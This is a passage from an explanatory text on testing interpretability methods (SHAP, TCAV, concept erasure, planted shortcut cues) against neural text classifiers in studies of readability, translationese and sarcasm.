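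The result for shuffled sentences is also ambiguous. Hicke and Mimno conclude that the networks depend heavily on word order, which is probably right. But a shuffled sentence still contains all its words, and the simpler classifier does better than Flan-T5-XL using those words alone. Shuffling must therefore have done more to Flan-T5-XL than remove the information in word order, probably because scrambled text was unlike its training data. Retraining on shuffled sentences would give a better estimate of how much word order reveals about an author.

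### Why a masked cue may still be readable

Masking can make a cue look too important because the masked input is unfamiliar to the classifier, but it can also make the cue look unimportant when the remaining context carries the same information. If an analyst masks the first verb in *Yesterday she unfastened the gate and went home*, *yesterday* and *went* still show that the sentence is about the past. Similarly, masking an article leaves the endings of any adjectives that agree with the noun, as in the Occitan sentences.

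The replacement text can also carry information. Reyes's labels still show how many people, places and dates a passage mentions. Hicke and Mimno replaced each name with a name placeholder, so their networks could still use the number and position of the names.

A more thorough test is to mask every word that shows the cue, then check whether the cue can still be recovered. The analyst can train a probe to predict it from the masked text, or ask people to guess it. If the probe or the people can still identify the tense of 95% of the sentences, a small drop in the classifier's accuracy is very weak evidence about whether it uses tense. The control is to mask the same number of other words, matched for frequency and length.

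SHAP is less vulnerable to this problem because it also masks words in combination. *Unfastened* gets credit from the samples in which *yesterday* and *went* are masked. The analyst still has to add the values of all three words to judge the influence of tense.

Replacing a cue with its opposite avoids the gap. If the analyst changes *yesterday she unfastened* to *today she unfastens* and the prediction changes from past to present, the network evidently uses at least one of the two words. The analyst can then try *yesterday she unfastens*, in which the two cues conflict, as they do in *lo tarma* in the invented language. Replacement works well for tense or gender, but a novelist's style has no obvious opposite.

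### What an expert sees in highlighted words

Many analysts skip the categories and read the highlighted text directly. In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, to distinguish news from opinion. They then read highlighted articles closely and ranked the highest-scoring tokens across 1,000 test articles. The network gave weight to signs of reported speech and expressions of time in news, and to expressive punctuation, evaluative adjectives and first-person pronouns in opinion articles.

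The scores came from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, not SHAP. This method works backwards from the network's output, dividing the score at each layer among the parts that contributed to it, until every token has a share. It doesn't mask inputs, so it needs no replacement token, but the result depends on the rules for dividing the score.

Escouflaire and colleagues report only markers that a linguist would have expected, since journalists learn to cite their sources and keep themselves out of news reports. The finding may well be correct, but an expert who reads hundreds of highlighted words will nearly always find some that fit their expectations. An explanation can be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful (accurate about what the network does).

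The earlier experiment by Bogaert and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. They trained CamemBERT 200 times on the same articles, changing only the random seed, and found 100 networks whose accuracies didn't differ significantly. On two short news texts, the networks' relevance scores were only weakly correlated, at about 0.12 to 0.18 for one text and 0.34 to 0.47 for the other. One network highlighted mainly punctuation and conjunctions, while another highlighted words for political actors, such as "parties" and "government". A discourse analyst could explain either pattern convincingly, and each explanation might be true of its own network, but neither would reliably describe how CamemBERT in general recognises news.

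People also choose different cues from those the network favours when both give the same answer. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) asked 42 readers to classify ten French texts and highlight the words that had influenced them. They compared the highlights with relevance scores from 100 networks. In one news text, readers mostly marked sources, dates and figures, while the networks gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb *commente* "comments". In an opinion text, readers chose evaluative verbs such as *gausser* "mock", while the networks gave more weight to connectives such as *toutefois* "however". An expert who saw only the words the networks weighted most could easily have accepted them as natural cues.

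The format of the highlights affects how convincing they look. Bogaert and colleagues sorted the networks' scores into four levels, so that each text had as many words at each level as in the human highlights. This made the networks' explanations look more human, especially when only the top level was shown, although the predictions hadn't changed. They warn that the sorting can also raise the measured similarity by creating ties. It makes the highlights usefully easier to read but adds no evidence that the network reasons like a person.

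Researchers can test an expert's interpretation by mixing the real highlights with fakes, which could give the same scores to other words of similar frequency and type. If experts who don't know which are which explain both equally well, their explanations of the real highlights are not evidence about the network.

Expert reading is still valuable because categories can miss how a word is used. A count of punctuation marks combines quotation marks, which often introduce a source in news, with exclamation marks, which often express the writer's attitude. Escouflaire and colleagues make this argument for discourse analysis, and one of the ten texts in the comparison with readers supports it. Its writer puts *absurdes* "absurd" in quotation marks to distance themselves from the word. Readers gave the word almost no weight, but the networks that chose "opinion" highlighted it and seemed to ignore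 the quotation marks. A table of categories would have recorded the word as an evaluative adjective, which is an expected cue for opinion. The same text begins three sentences in a row with *Et oui* "And yes", a pattern that readers almost always marked and that a count of single words would miss.

All 42 readers called that text opinion, while 57 of the 100 networks called it news. For those 57, the most prominent word was *autorise* "authorizes", the main verb of the only quoted sentence. An expert might infer that the networks treat quoted speech as a sign of news. To test this, the analyst could rewrite the quotation as the writer's own statement, make an equally large change elsewhere for comparison, and count how many of the 57 networks switch to "opinion" in each case.

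## Comparing a neural classifier with a feature-based one

An analyst can also study a network indirectly by training a second, more transparent classifier on named features for the same task. SHAP or ablation shows which features the second classifier relies on, and the analyst then tests whether the network uses the same information. These features give the analyst a list of cues to look for, so the search depends less on what an expert happens to notice in highlighted text.

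If both classifiers respond to the same cues in the same direction, the network has probably learned something a linguist would recognise. Weaker evidence is easy to mistake for this. Suppose a classifier that receives only noun endings in the invented language gets 90% right, and so does a network that reads phrases such as *la mirena*. The network may use only the article, and its predictions would still correlate with the ending because *la* and *-a* usually occur together. The ending might even be easy to read from the network's internal vectors, since a pretrained network encodes much about a word that a particular task doesn't require. To show that the network uses the ending, the analyst has to change the ending, or its trace inside the network, and see whether the prediction changes.

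### Grading sentences in five languages

Wong and Tanner applied this strategy to 9,685 sentences in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. Each sentence had a level from A1 (easiest) to C2 (hardest). They used 60% of the sentences for training, 10% for choosing settings and 30% for testing.

They clustered the features so that any two in the same cluster had a rank correlation above 0.70 in absolute value. From each cluster they kept the feature that correlated best with the level, which left 32 to 35 features for each language other than English. Two of the remaining features can still have a correlation above 0.70, because this kind of clustering keeps two groups separate if even one pair of features across them correlates less than that.

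For each language, Wong and Tanner trained a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which separates classes with the widest possible margin) and an ensemble of decision trees. The three classifiers' SHAP values were on different scales, so Wong and Tanner averaged each feature's rank instead. Measures of length ranked first and second in every language. For the two linear classifiers, they used conditional filling, which can credit a feature that a classifier hardly uses, so the ranking is a somewhat rough guide to which features these classifiers rely on.

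For each language, they then fine-tuned XLM-R, which was pretrained on many languages, and a more specialised network, such as BERT for English or CamemBERT for French. Next, they looked for the top ten features inside these networks.

### Concept activation vectors

For this they used Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method for images, with questions such as how much stripes matter to the class "zebra". A network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a new vector. TCAV looks for a direction in one layer's vectors that corresponds to a concept, then tests whether a small step in that direction changes the output. For the number of characters, the steps are:

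1. Take the 100 sentences with the most characters, and 100 random sentences.
2. Run both sets through the network and record each sentence's vector at the chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector *v*.
4. For each test sentence *x* of level *k*, calculate how fast the probability of *k* rises as the sentence's vector moves in the direction of *v*.
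5. Count the sentences for which it rises.

The rate in step 4 is a directional derivative:

D(*x*) = ∇*p*ₖ(*x*) · *v*

where *p*ₖ is the probability of level *k*, and the gradient ∇*p*ₖ lists how fast that probability rises with each number in the layer's vector. The TCAV score is the share of sentences with a positive derivative:

TCAV = |{*x* in *X*ₖ : D(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*ₖ|

where *X*ₖ is the set of test sentences of level *k*. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). For a C2 sentence with the gradient (0.5, −0.1), the derivative is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so moving towards longer sentences makes C2 more likely. If this happens for 160 of 200 C2 sentences, the score is 0.80.

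The step 3 classifier's accuracy measures *separability*, or how well a linear model can predict the concept from the layer, while the derivative measures whether the output changes with the concept. For example, a network could store length in the first of the layer's two numbers and base its output only on the second. Length would then be perfectly separable, with *v* = (1, 0), but every derivative would be zero.

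In practice *v* is never exactly right, which makes the score unreliable for unused concepts. If the output always rises with the second number, a tiny positive error in the second part of *v* gives a score of 1 and a tiny negative error gives 0. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that more examples make *v* more accurate but don't remove this instability, because the score counts signs and ignores size. It replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth one in which a derivative near zero counts as about half. Because the original score ignores size, a very weak but consistent influence can also produce a score near 1.

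The vector also depends on which random examples the analyst draws, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out. Wong and Tanner therefore repeated the procedure with 500 or 1,000 random sets per concept and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. This test is easier to pass than it looks because the runs reuse much of the same data. In French, they drew 500 sets of 100 from only 1,001 sentences, so each sentence appeared in about 50 sets, and they used the same 100 concept sentences every time. A significant result therefore shows that the choice of random sentences hardly matters, but not that other concept sentences, or a network retrained from a different seed, would give the same answer.

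### Agreement in four languages

The table compares the best feature-based classifier with the better network in each language. The score is a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors in level more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the labels, and 0 means chance agreement. The last column gives the network and layers in which the TCAV directions matched SHAP.

| Language | Sentences | Best feature-based kappa | Best network kappa | Where directions matched |
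|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,822 | 0.75 | 0.83 | BERT, layers 0–5 |
| French | 1,669 | 0.78 | 0.83 | CamemBERT, layers 6–11 |
| Hindi | 1,491 | 0.77 | 0.83 | XLM-R, layers 3–5 |
| Russian | 1,758 | 0.76 | 0.86 | RuBERT, layers 4–6 |
| Arabic | 1,945 | 0.65 | 0.85 | None |

English BERT has the clearest pattern. Moving its vectors towards more characters, nouns or determiners makes C2 more likely and A1 less likely, while moving them towards more pronouns per word does the opposite, as in the feature-based classifiers. English XLM-R has almost the same kappa as BERT, 0.82, but shows almost none of this consistency, and some of its scores vary widely between layers.

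The matches cover four of the ten networks, and none extends across all 12 layers. Wong and Tanner chose the layer groups by looking for where the pattern held for most features. They required the layers to be neighbours, which is sensible, but 12 layers contain 55 runs of three or more, so some may match by chance. Fixing the layers in advance and testing a newly trained network would remove this doubt.

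The ten concepts in each language overlap, so they don't provide ten separate pieces of evidence. The 100 sentences with the most nouns are mostly long, and so are the 100 with the most determiners or adpositions. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such concepts entangled. The vector for one also separates examples of the other, so its score includes the other's effect. In a skin-cancer classifier, they found that entanglement made the explanations uninterpretable. They recommend checking how similar the vectors of related concepts are. For readability, comparing sentences that have many nouns with random sentences of the same length would also help. Without that control, the English result may largely show that BERT treats long sentences as hard.

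### Why the type-token ratio points the other way

The type-token ratio falls as sentences get longer, which is why a high ratio points towards the easy levels. If a sentence of 10 words has nine different ones and a sentence of 40 words has 32, for example, the ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The length-corrected measure, which points the other way in Arabic, Hindi and Russian, is the Uber Index:

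Uber = (log *N*)² / log(*N*/*V*)

where *N* is the number of words and *V* the number of different words. With base-10 logarithms, it rises from 21.9 for the short sentence to 26.5 for the long one, because the larger *N* in the numerator outweighs the repetition. Wong and Tanner interpret the index as vocabulary richness with length controlled. This is reasonable for longer texts, but in a sentence with no repeated words the formula divides by zero. Many short sentences repeat nothing, so the value that the software substitutes could affect the feature's direction.

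The networks also matched SHAP on the type-token ratio. This is an easy test, even though the direction is surprising, because the 100 sentences with the highest ratio have no repeated words and most of them are probably short. Moving towards them is much the same as moving away from the long sentences in the other concept sets.

### Arabic, and the word "validation"

In Arabic, linear classifiers separated the top concepts with 0.90 to 0.98 accuracy in both networks, but moving along the concept vectors didn't consistently raise or lower the probabilities of A1 and C2. An analyst who tested only separability would have reported that the Arabic networks agreed with the feature-based classifiers.

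Wong and Tanner suggest that Arabic morphology may weaken the link between surface counts and difficulty, because Arabic builds words by fitting vowel patterns into consonant roots. The kappa scores are consistent with this. The better Arabic network beats the best feature-based classifier by 0.20, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 in the other languages, so it may well use information that the features don't include. The concept sentences are another possible cause. Most of the roughly 15,000 Arabic sentences in the pool came from a second corpus, of school materials. If the most extreme sentences came mainly from one corpus, the vectors would partly separate corpora instead of concepts. This can't be the whole explanation, since the English pool was also mixed and BERT still showed the expected pattern.

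Wong and Tanner "read these results as validation" and write that the networks' performance gains come from features researchers already trust. Calling the results validation is defensible if it means that some networks respond to length and related properties in the expected direction. The claim about the gains doesn't follow, because the feature-based classifiers already had those features and had a lower kappa in every language. The gains must come from information outside the features or from a better way of combining them, and TCAV can't distinguish between the two. Wong and Tanner name causal methods, which intervene inside the network, as a next step.

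### Swapping features and classifiers

Researchers who study *translationese* have tested directly whether a network's advantage comes from its features or its classifier. Translationese is the set of systematic differences between translated texts and texts originally written in the same language. For example, translations may use simpler words or keep some of the source language's grammar.

Pylypenko, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification*, trained several classifiers on paragraphs from the European Parliament. A support vector machine with 108 handcrafted features was about 20 percentage points less accurate than BERT. Many of the features correlated with the networks' predictions, but the most important ones differed between the two kinds of classifier, so the correlations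 alone would have greatly overstated the agreement between them.

In a follow-up, Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Translationese*, exchanged the inputs of the two classifiers. They used 42,000 German paragraphs, half of them translated from Spanish:

| Input | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 108 handcrafted features | Support vector machine | 73.2% |
| 108 handcrafted features | BERT's final linear layer | 72.0% |
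| 108 handcrafted features | Full BERT network, trained from scratch | 72.8% |
| Vector from fine-tuned BERT | Support vector machine | 92.0% |
| Text | Fine-tuned BERT | 92.2% |

The researchers conclude that the difference comes from the features, not the classifiers. The third row is the best evidence, because even a large network couldn't do better with the 108 numbers. The fourth row is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning had already arranged BERT's vectors so that a linear layer could separate the two classes, and another linear classifier was almost bound to succeed. A similar experiment with the readability features would show whether they can support the networks' higher scores.

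Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues also asked whether BERT learns the handcrafted features along with others. They trained a network to predict the 108 features from the text, then fine-tuned it to detect translations. It reached 89.3% accuracy, the same as a network trained from scratch. They think the handcrafted features are probably a subset of what BERT learns, but they acknowledge that fine-tuning may instead have discarded the features, which would also be consistent with the equal accuracy.

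To see what BERT had learned, they used *integrated gradients*. This method moves the input in small steps from blank tokens to the real text, adds up the gradients along the way, and so divides the change in output among the tokens. The tokens that pointed most strongly towards "translated" included *nicaragua*, *colombia* and *bilbao*, while *stuttgart* pointed towards "original". The network had apparently learned to use place names, because speakers of Spanish and German talk about different places. Bullet points also pointed towards "original", probably because of how the corpus was formatted.

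Other tokens may be real signs of translation. Simple past forms such as *sagte* "said" pointed towards "translated", perhaps because translators of speeches chose a tense more usual in written German. Semicolons did too, perhaps because of a habit carried over from Spanish. But the researchers ranked tokens by average score, which often brings rare words to the top, as it did for names in the novels Hicke and Mimno studied. The list shows that names can influence BERT, but not how much of its accuracy depends on them.

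### How much of the accuracy comes from topic

In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this on the same paragraphs. They call the use of such accidental signals "Clever Hans" behaviour, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

They first sorted the paragraphs into topics using software that had no access to the labels. Then they gave each topic the label of most of its paragraphs and counted how many paragraphs were labeled correctly. For example, a topic with 60 original and 40 translated paragraphs contributes 60 correct answers out of 100. The best result was 62%, with 207 topics, and 10 to 30 topics did almost as well. Picking the majority guarantees at least 50%, and 207 random groups of equal size would reach about 53%, so chance explains only about 3 of the 12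 points above 50%.

Borah and colleagues propose 62% as a "topic floor", a safer baseline than 50% for these data. They add that BERT may not use the topics, and that some topics may contain real signs of translation. They also call 62% an upper bound on what topic can predict. That claim is too strong, because each paragraph received only one topic, and a classifier that used mixtures of topics or individual place names might do better.

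Next, they replaced names with labels for a person, place or organisation and fine-tuned BERT again. Accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. When they masked names only at test time, accuracy was 90%. The names that the software found therefore account for little of BERT's accuracy. However, the software found only 42% of names in a hand-annotated sample, and *alpen* "Alps" was still among the strongest signs of an original text after masking. If the software had found more names, the drop might have been larger.

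The most drastic test replaced every word with its part-of-speech tag. A smaller BERT, pretrained on tagged sentences from Wikipedia, still got 78% right. This is strong evidence that grammar alone distinguishes the translations, since the tags contain no place names or vocabulary. The 108 handcrafted features reached only 73.2%, so the order of the tags seems to carry information that those features miss. Because the smaller BERT is a different network, its accuracy doesn't show how much the original BERT relied on grammar.

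### Later work on translated text

Chen and Toral (2025) studied the name problem in machine translation. In *From Shortcuts to Balance*, they trained networks to distinguish news sentences written in English or Chinese from Google translations of German news. Masking names in the training data lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 84.3% in English and from 92.6% to 92.0% in Chinese, and reduced the attribution scores of names relative to other words. As in the earlier masking experiments, the placeholders still show which sentences contain a name. In the Chinese test set, labelling every sentence with a name as original and every other sentence as translated would be right 60% of the time.

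Chen and Toral recovered some of the loss by adding synthetic speech, which raised English accuracy to 85.1%. The gain is about 22 of 2,998 test sentences, and software generated the speech from the same sentences, so it added no independent evidence. The speech component also gave relatively more weight to names in the combined English network than it did alone, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from the cue that masking was supposed to suppress.

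*Lost in Translation, and Found* (Wein, Serbina and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 94% for a neural network that classified texts as originally written in English or translated into it. The study found that the network's performance depended on a collection of linguistic features, several of which match theories of translationese, and that pretrained networks pick up these features without fine-tuning. A feature already present before fine-tuning isn't evidence of what the network learned from the task, so tests of separability should include the pretrained network as a control.

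Feature-based classifiers also remain useful for this research. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) used one with structural features, and its F1 on whole documents was between 74% and 84%. The signal came mainly from combinations of features. For example, personal pronouns contributed to predictions for spoken English although their frequency didn't differ significantly between the classes. An analyst who looks for one feature at a time in a neural network could miss such a combination even if the network uses it too.

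### Erasing a concept from the network

TCAV tests a very small step along a concept's direction. The concept erasure that analysts apply to embeddings also works on the vectors inside a network. It removes the concept altogether, which makes it a more direct test of use. The simplest version subtracts the part of each vector *h* that lies along the concept vector *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

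The remaining layers then process *h*′ as usual. LEACE is more thorough because it removes every linear trace of the concept. If English BERT graded sentences just as well after LEACE erased length, it would be hard to argue that the model needs length information at that layer.

Erasure can remove too much because linguistic properties overlap. Suppose one coordinate of a layer's vector encodes sentence length and another encodes the number of clauses, with a correlation of 0.8. To stop a linear model from predicting length, LEACE has to remove the part of the clause coordinate that length explains, which is 0.8², or 64% of its variance. A network that grades sentences only by their number of clauses would get worse after length is erased.

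*UNMASK* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether one sentence entails another. Networks often answer "yes" because the sentences share words, which fails for pairs such as *The teacher thanked the pupil* and *The pupil thanked the teacher*. On three kinds of misleading pair, ordinary BERT was right 1% to 10% of the time, and BERT with LEACE 34% to 50%. But LEACE lowered accuracy on pairs with real entailment to 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, a related network. Every other method in the comparison kept it above 97%, so LEACE probably removed information that the networks needed. Successful erasure could also explain part of the fall, if the networks had been getting these pairs right by counting shared words.

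Erasure can also remove too little, leaving the concept in nonlinear traces or in other parts of the network. If the analyst erases length from the vector of one token, later layers may rebuild it from the other tokens. Erasing it only at the last layer may be too late, because earlier layers may already have turned length into an estimate of difficulty. The predictions could then stay the same even though length had determined them.

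The analyst can train a nonlinear probe on the later layers to check whether the concept has survived or returned. The analyst can also erase an unrelated concept that accounts for a similar amount of the vectors' variance, to see how much damage any erasure would do. For the readability networks, the most useful comparison would be to erase length first, then test whether also erasing the number of nouns or determiners changes the grades further.

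## Testing the checks on classifiers whose cues are known

Nobody knew for certain which cues the readability and translation networks used, so researchers could only compare their results with linguistic theory or with another classifier. Such a comparison can't validate an attribution method such as SHAP. Suppose a classifier for the invented language uses only the article, but a faulty method gives most of the credit to the ending. A linguist who expects endings to matter would accept that result, and might reject a method that correctly gave all the credit to the article.

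Researchers often test attribution methods on texts in which people have marked the evidence for the right answer. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with good scores on other tests often fail to find the marked words. The method may be at fault, or the classifier may have used other words. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a classifier whose decisive cue they already know, usually because they planted it.

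### Planting a cue in the training data

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure for this:

1. Choose a rule, such as "one made-up word means a negative review and another means a positive one".
2. Copy some real texts, insert the made-up words (the markers) at random places, and label the copies by the rule, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data.
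3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain markers. The first should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Rank the words of each text with every attribution method, and count how many of the top words are markers.

They planted three rules in short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest, a single marker decides the label. In the second, the marker counts only if another special word is present. In the third, the order of two markers decides the label. The classifiers trained on planted data labelled at least 99.7% of the marked texts correctly, while those trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly.

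The table gives each method's precision, the share of its top one or two words that were markers. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word.

| Method | BERT, one marker | BERT, two markers | LSTM, one marker | LSTM, two markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
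| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's vector, and gradient-times-input multiplies that response by the vector. LIME repeatedly deletes or masks random words and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. No method was best for both networks. Small choices also had large effects on the results. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of measuring its length, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative numbers cancelled out.

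The check in step 4 is less convincing for the two-marker rules. Every marked test text contained both markers, so a classifier that looked only at the deciding marker would also have scored 100%. A precision of 0.5 would be the correct result for such a classifier. Bastings and colleagues tried to prevent this by inserting single markers into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. Testing the classifiers on texts with only one marker would have shown whether they succeeded.

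### Planted rules and SHAP

Bastings and colleagues didn't test SHAP, and neither did *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which compared a new attention-based method with LIME and integrated gradients. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) included SHAP in a keyword task for a small version of BERT. It added misleading words only after training, so the classifier could not learn them from the training data. This design can reveal when an explanation attributes influence to a word that the classifier ignores, provided that someone has checked that the classifier does ignore it.

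Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared SHAP with one-word deletion in language models that return a probability for each option on a fixed list. The task was to judge the urgency of notes from an emergency department. Delaunay added an instruction to treat a routine note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as *velvet* or *cobalt*. Without the instruction, the models gave these notes less than a 2% chance of being emergencies. The table gives precision in the cases where a model obeyed the rule:

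| Rule | Cases | One-word deletion | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Either of two code words | 28 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Any of three code words | 28 | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Both of two code words | 26 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| One code word, with a decoy | 24 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Deleting one word at a time fails when the code words are redundant. If *cobalt* is still in the note, removing *velvet* leaves the probability at 0.97 or higher. Kernel SHAP avoids this problem because it also removes words in combination. But it assigns two code words equal attributions whether the rule requires one or both, so Delaunay needed an interaction index to tell the rules apart.

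On ordinary sentence pairs, with the smallest model, people had marked 58% to 59% of the top words from deletion as evidence, compared with 53% to 57% of those from Kernel SHAP. A researcher who chose a method by its agreement with people would therefore have picked deletion, which misses redundant code words.

Kernel SHAP's perfect scores come from an easy test. The models received the rule as an instruction instead of learning it, and a single odd word could switch the answer completely. A linguistic cue usually shifts the probability by less and overlaps with other cues. The results for the four models may also come from only a subset of the cases. They cover 148 cases, including 20 with capitalised code words, but the reported rates at which the models obeyed the rule imply about 529.

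### Networks trained on formal grammars

A planted word can't test whether a method finds relations between words. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to recognise strings from artificial languages, then tested whether methods that measure interactions between features recovered the grammar. In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. An incorrect string has one of those two symbols changed. A network that gets every string right must compare the two symbols, so their interaction should be the strongest.

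The second language consists of properly nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket should interact most with its closing partner. Jumelet and Zuidema ranked each bracket's interactions and scaled the partner's rank from 0 to 1, so that guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The score depended greatly on what replaced the missing brackets, a choice they call the baseline:

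| Method | Zero vector | Other bracket type | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both brackets | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.991 |

The two Shapley indices did little better than guessing when a vector of zeros, a common choice, replaced each missing bracket. They were almost perfect when a square bracket replaced each missing round one and vice versa. That replacement works because swapping both members of a pair leaves a correct string, but English words have no counterparts that can be swapped this way. Conditional filling did nearly as well without relying on this property, although it requires knowing which brackets can occur together.

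A network could reach 100% accuracy on Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket language without learning anything about nesting, although they write that this accuracy is possible only by using the grammar. Each incorrect string differs from a correct one by a single bracket, so the network could simply check that there are as many opening as closing brackets of each type. The almost perfect interaction scores suggest that it did learn nesting, since a network that only counted brackets would not be expected to link each one to its own partner. But this argument uses the methods to confirm that the network learned the rule, when the rule was supposed to test the methods. Testing the network on strings such as `([)]`, which have the right totals but the wrong nesting, would be an independent check.

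The best baseline for brackets was also not the best one for English. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the methods to RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable, and tested whether words interacted most with the words they depend on grammatically. The zero vector gave some of the highest scores, between 0.70 and 0.75 for these three methods, while independent filling gave 0.49 to 0.70. Nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa uses, so the lower scores may be due to the network as much as the methods.

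### Varying wording and delivery separately

When researchers can't plant a cue, they can edit it and watch the prediction. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, did this with two cues to sarcasm, the speaker's words and the way the speaker says them. The study concerns recorded speech, but its two-by-two design also suits text. Every recording has four versions: the original, one with flattened pitch and loudness, one with unintelligible words, and one with both changes. These are the AUCs of Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, on 3,960 Mandarin recordings:

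| | Words intelligible | Words unintelligible |
|---|---|---|
| Original delivery | 0.734 | 0.549 |
| Flattened delivery | 0.688 | 0.471 |

Each effect is a difference from the version that lacks both cues:

- Wording: 0.688 − 0.471 = 0.217
- Delivery: 0.549 − 0.471 = 0.078
- Interaction: 0.734 − 0.688 − 0.549 + 0.471 = −0.032

The interaction is negative because the two cues together add 0.263, slightly less than the 0.295 they add separately. These four numbers also give the exact Shapley values for the AUC, 0.201 for wording and 0.062 for delivery. On 690 English recordings, the wording effect was 0.326, the delivery effect was 0.027 and the interaction was +0.079, so the cues added more together than separately.

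Recording length distorted the English results. Sarcastic recordings averaged 5.77 seconds and the others 4.45, and the model gave longer unintelligible recordings lower sarcasm scores. Sun and colleagues therefore weighted the recordings so that both classes counted equally within each range of durations. This reduced the advantage of keeping the words over keeping the delivery from 0.299 to 0.135 in English and raised it from 0.139 to 0.148 in Mandarin. The confidence intervals for both adjusted figures were above zero.

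The edits don't separate the cues perfectly. The flattened recordings keep their rhythm and pauses, and the Mandarin ones keep half their pitch variation because pitch distinguishes words. Flattening also made the words harder for software to recognise. Text allows cleaner edits. Adding one more version, *today she unfastened*, to the earlier changes to *yesterday she unfastened* would complete a two-by-two design.

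Sun and colleagues also found that a model can respond to a cue without using it well. Restoring the original delivery to unintelligible speech raised the sarcasm score of 75% of the Mandarin recordings and 82% of the English ones. But the size of the change barely distinguished sarcastic recordings from sincere ones (AUC 0.566 for Mandarin and 0.524 for English), and the model still classified every recording as sincere.

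Small, known edits can test an attribution method directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a network, using 100 pairs of texts that differed by one insertion or removal. SHAP distinguished the edited features from others with an AUC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520, close to guessing, for removals. The edits were an imperfect standard, because the network's measured response went in the expected direction for only 70% of insertions and 77% of removals.

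An analyst testing a classifier trained on ordinary data first needs candidate cues to edit. In *UNMASK*, a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't require. It also writes a true-or-false test for each pattern, so the cue is defined before anyone edits it.

### Removing the sentences an explanation selects

Removal tests need no planted cue. If an explanation identifies the sentences that matter most to a classifier, deleting them should change the prediction more than deleting other sentences. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Scoring to Explanations*, using models that rated teachers' feedback from 1 to 7 in 15-minute transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. For fine-tuned networks such as BERT, SHAP ranked the sentences. The other models were large language models, which were given instructions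 and examples in a prompt and selected ten influential sentences themselves.

Bueno and colleagues deleted the ten sentences one by one. They also exchanged the selections between the two kinds of model and, as a control, deleted random sentences of similar length. The table gives the total fall in the rating after ten deletions, with a negative number for a rise:

| Model giving the rating | Its own ten sentences | Random sentences | Sentences from the other kind of model |
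|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.329 | 0.082 | 0.019 to 0.022 |
| ALBERT base | 0.219 | 0.075 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | 0.049 | −0.064 | 0.003 to 0.007 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.388 | −0.036 | 1.280 to 1.435 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 | −0.076 | −0.567 to 0.133 |
| Mistral Small | 0.033 | 0.016 | −0.163 to 0.049 |

Deleting the sentences chosen by SHAP changed BERT's and ALBERT's ratings much more than deleting random ones. Deleting the language models' choices hardly affected the fine-tuned networks, even less than random deletions did. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are more faithful and transfer robustly between architectures. Qwen3 fits this conclusion, but the other two language models do not fit it well, because deleting the same kind of selection sometimes lowered their ratings and sometimes raised them. For DeBERTa, the most accurate of the fine-tuned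 networks, random deletions changed the rating more than deleting SHAP's choices did.

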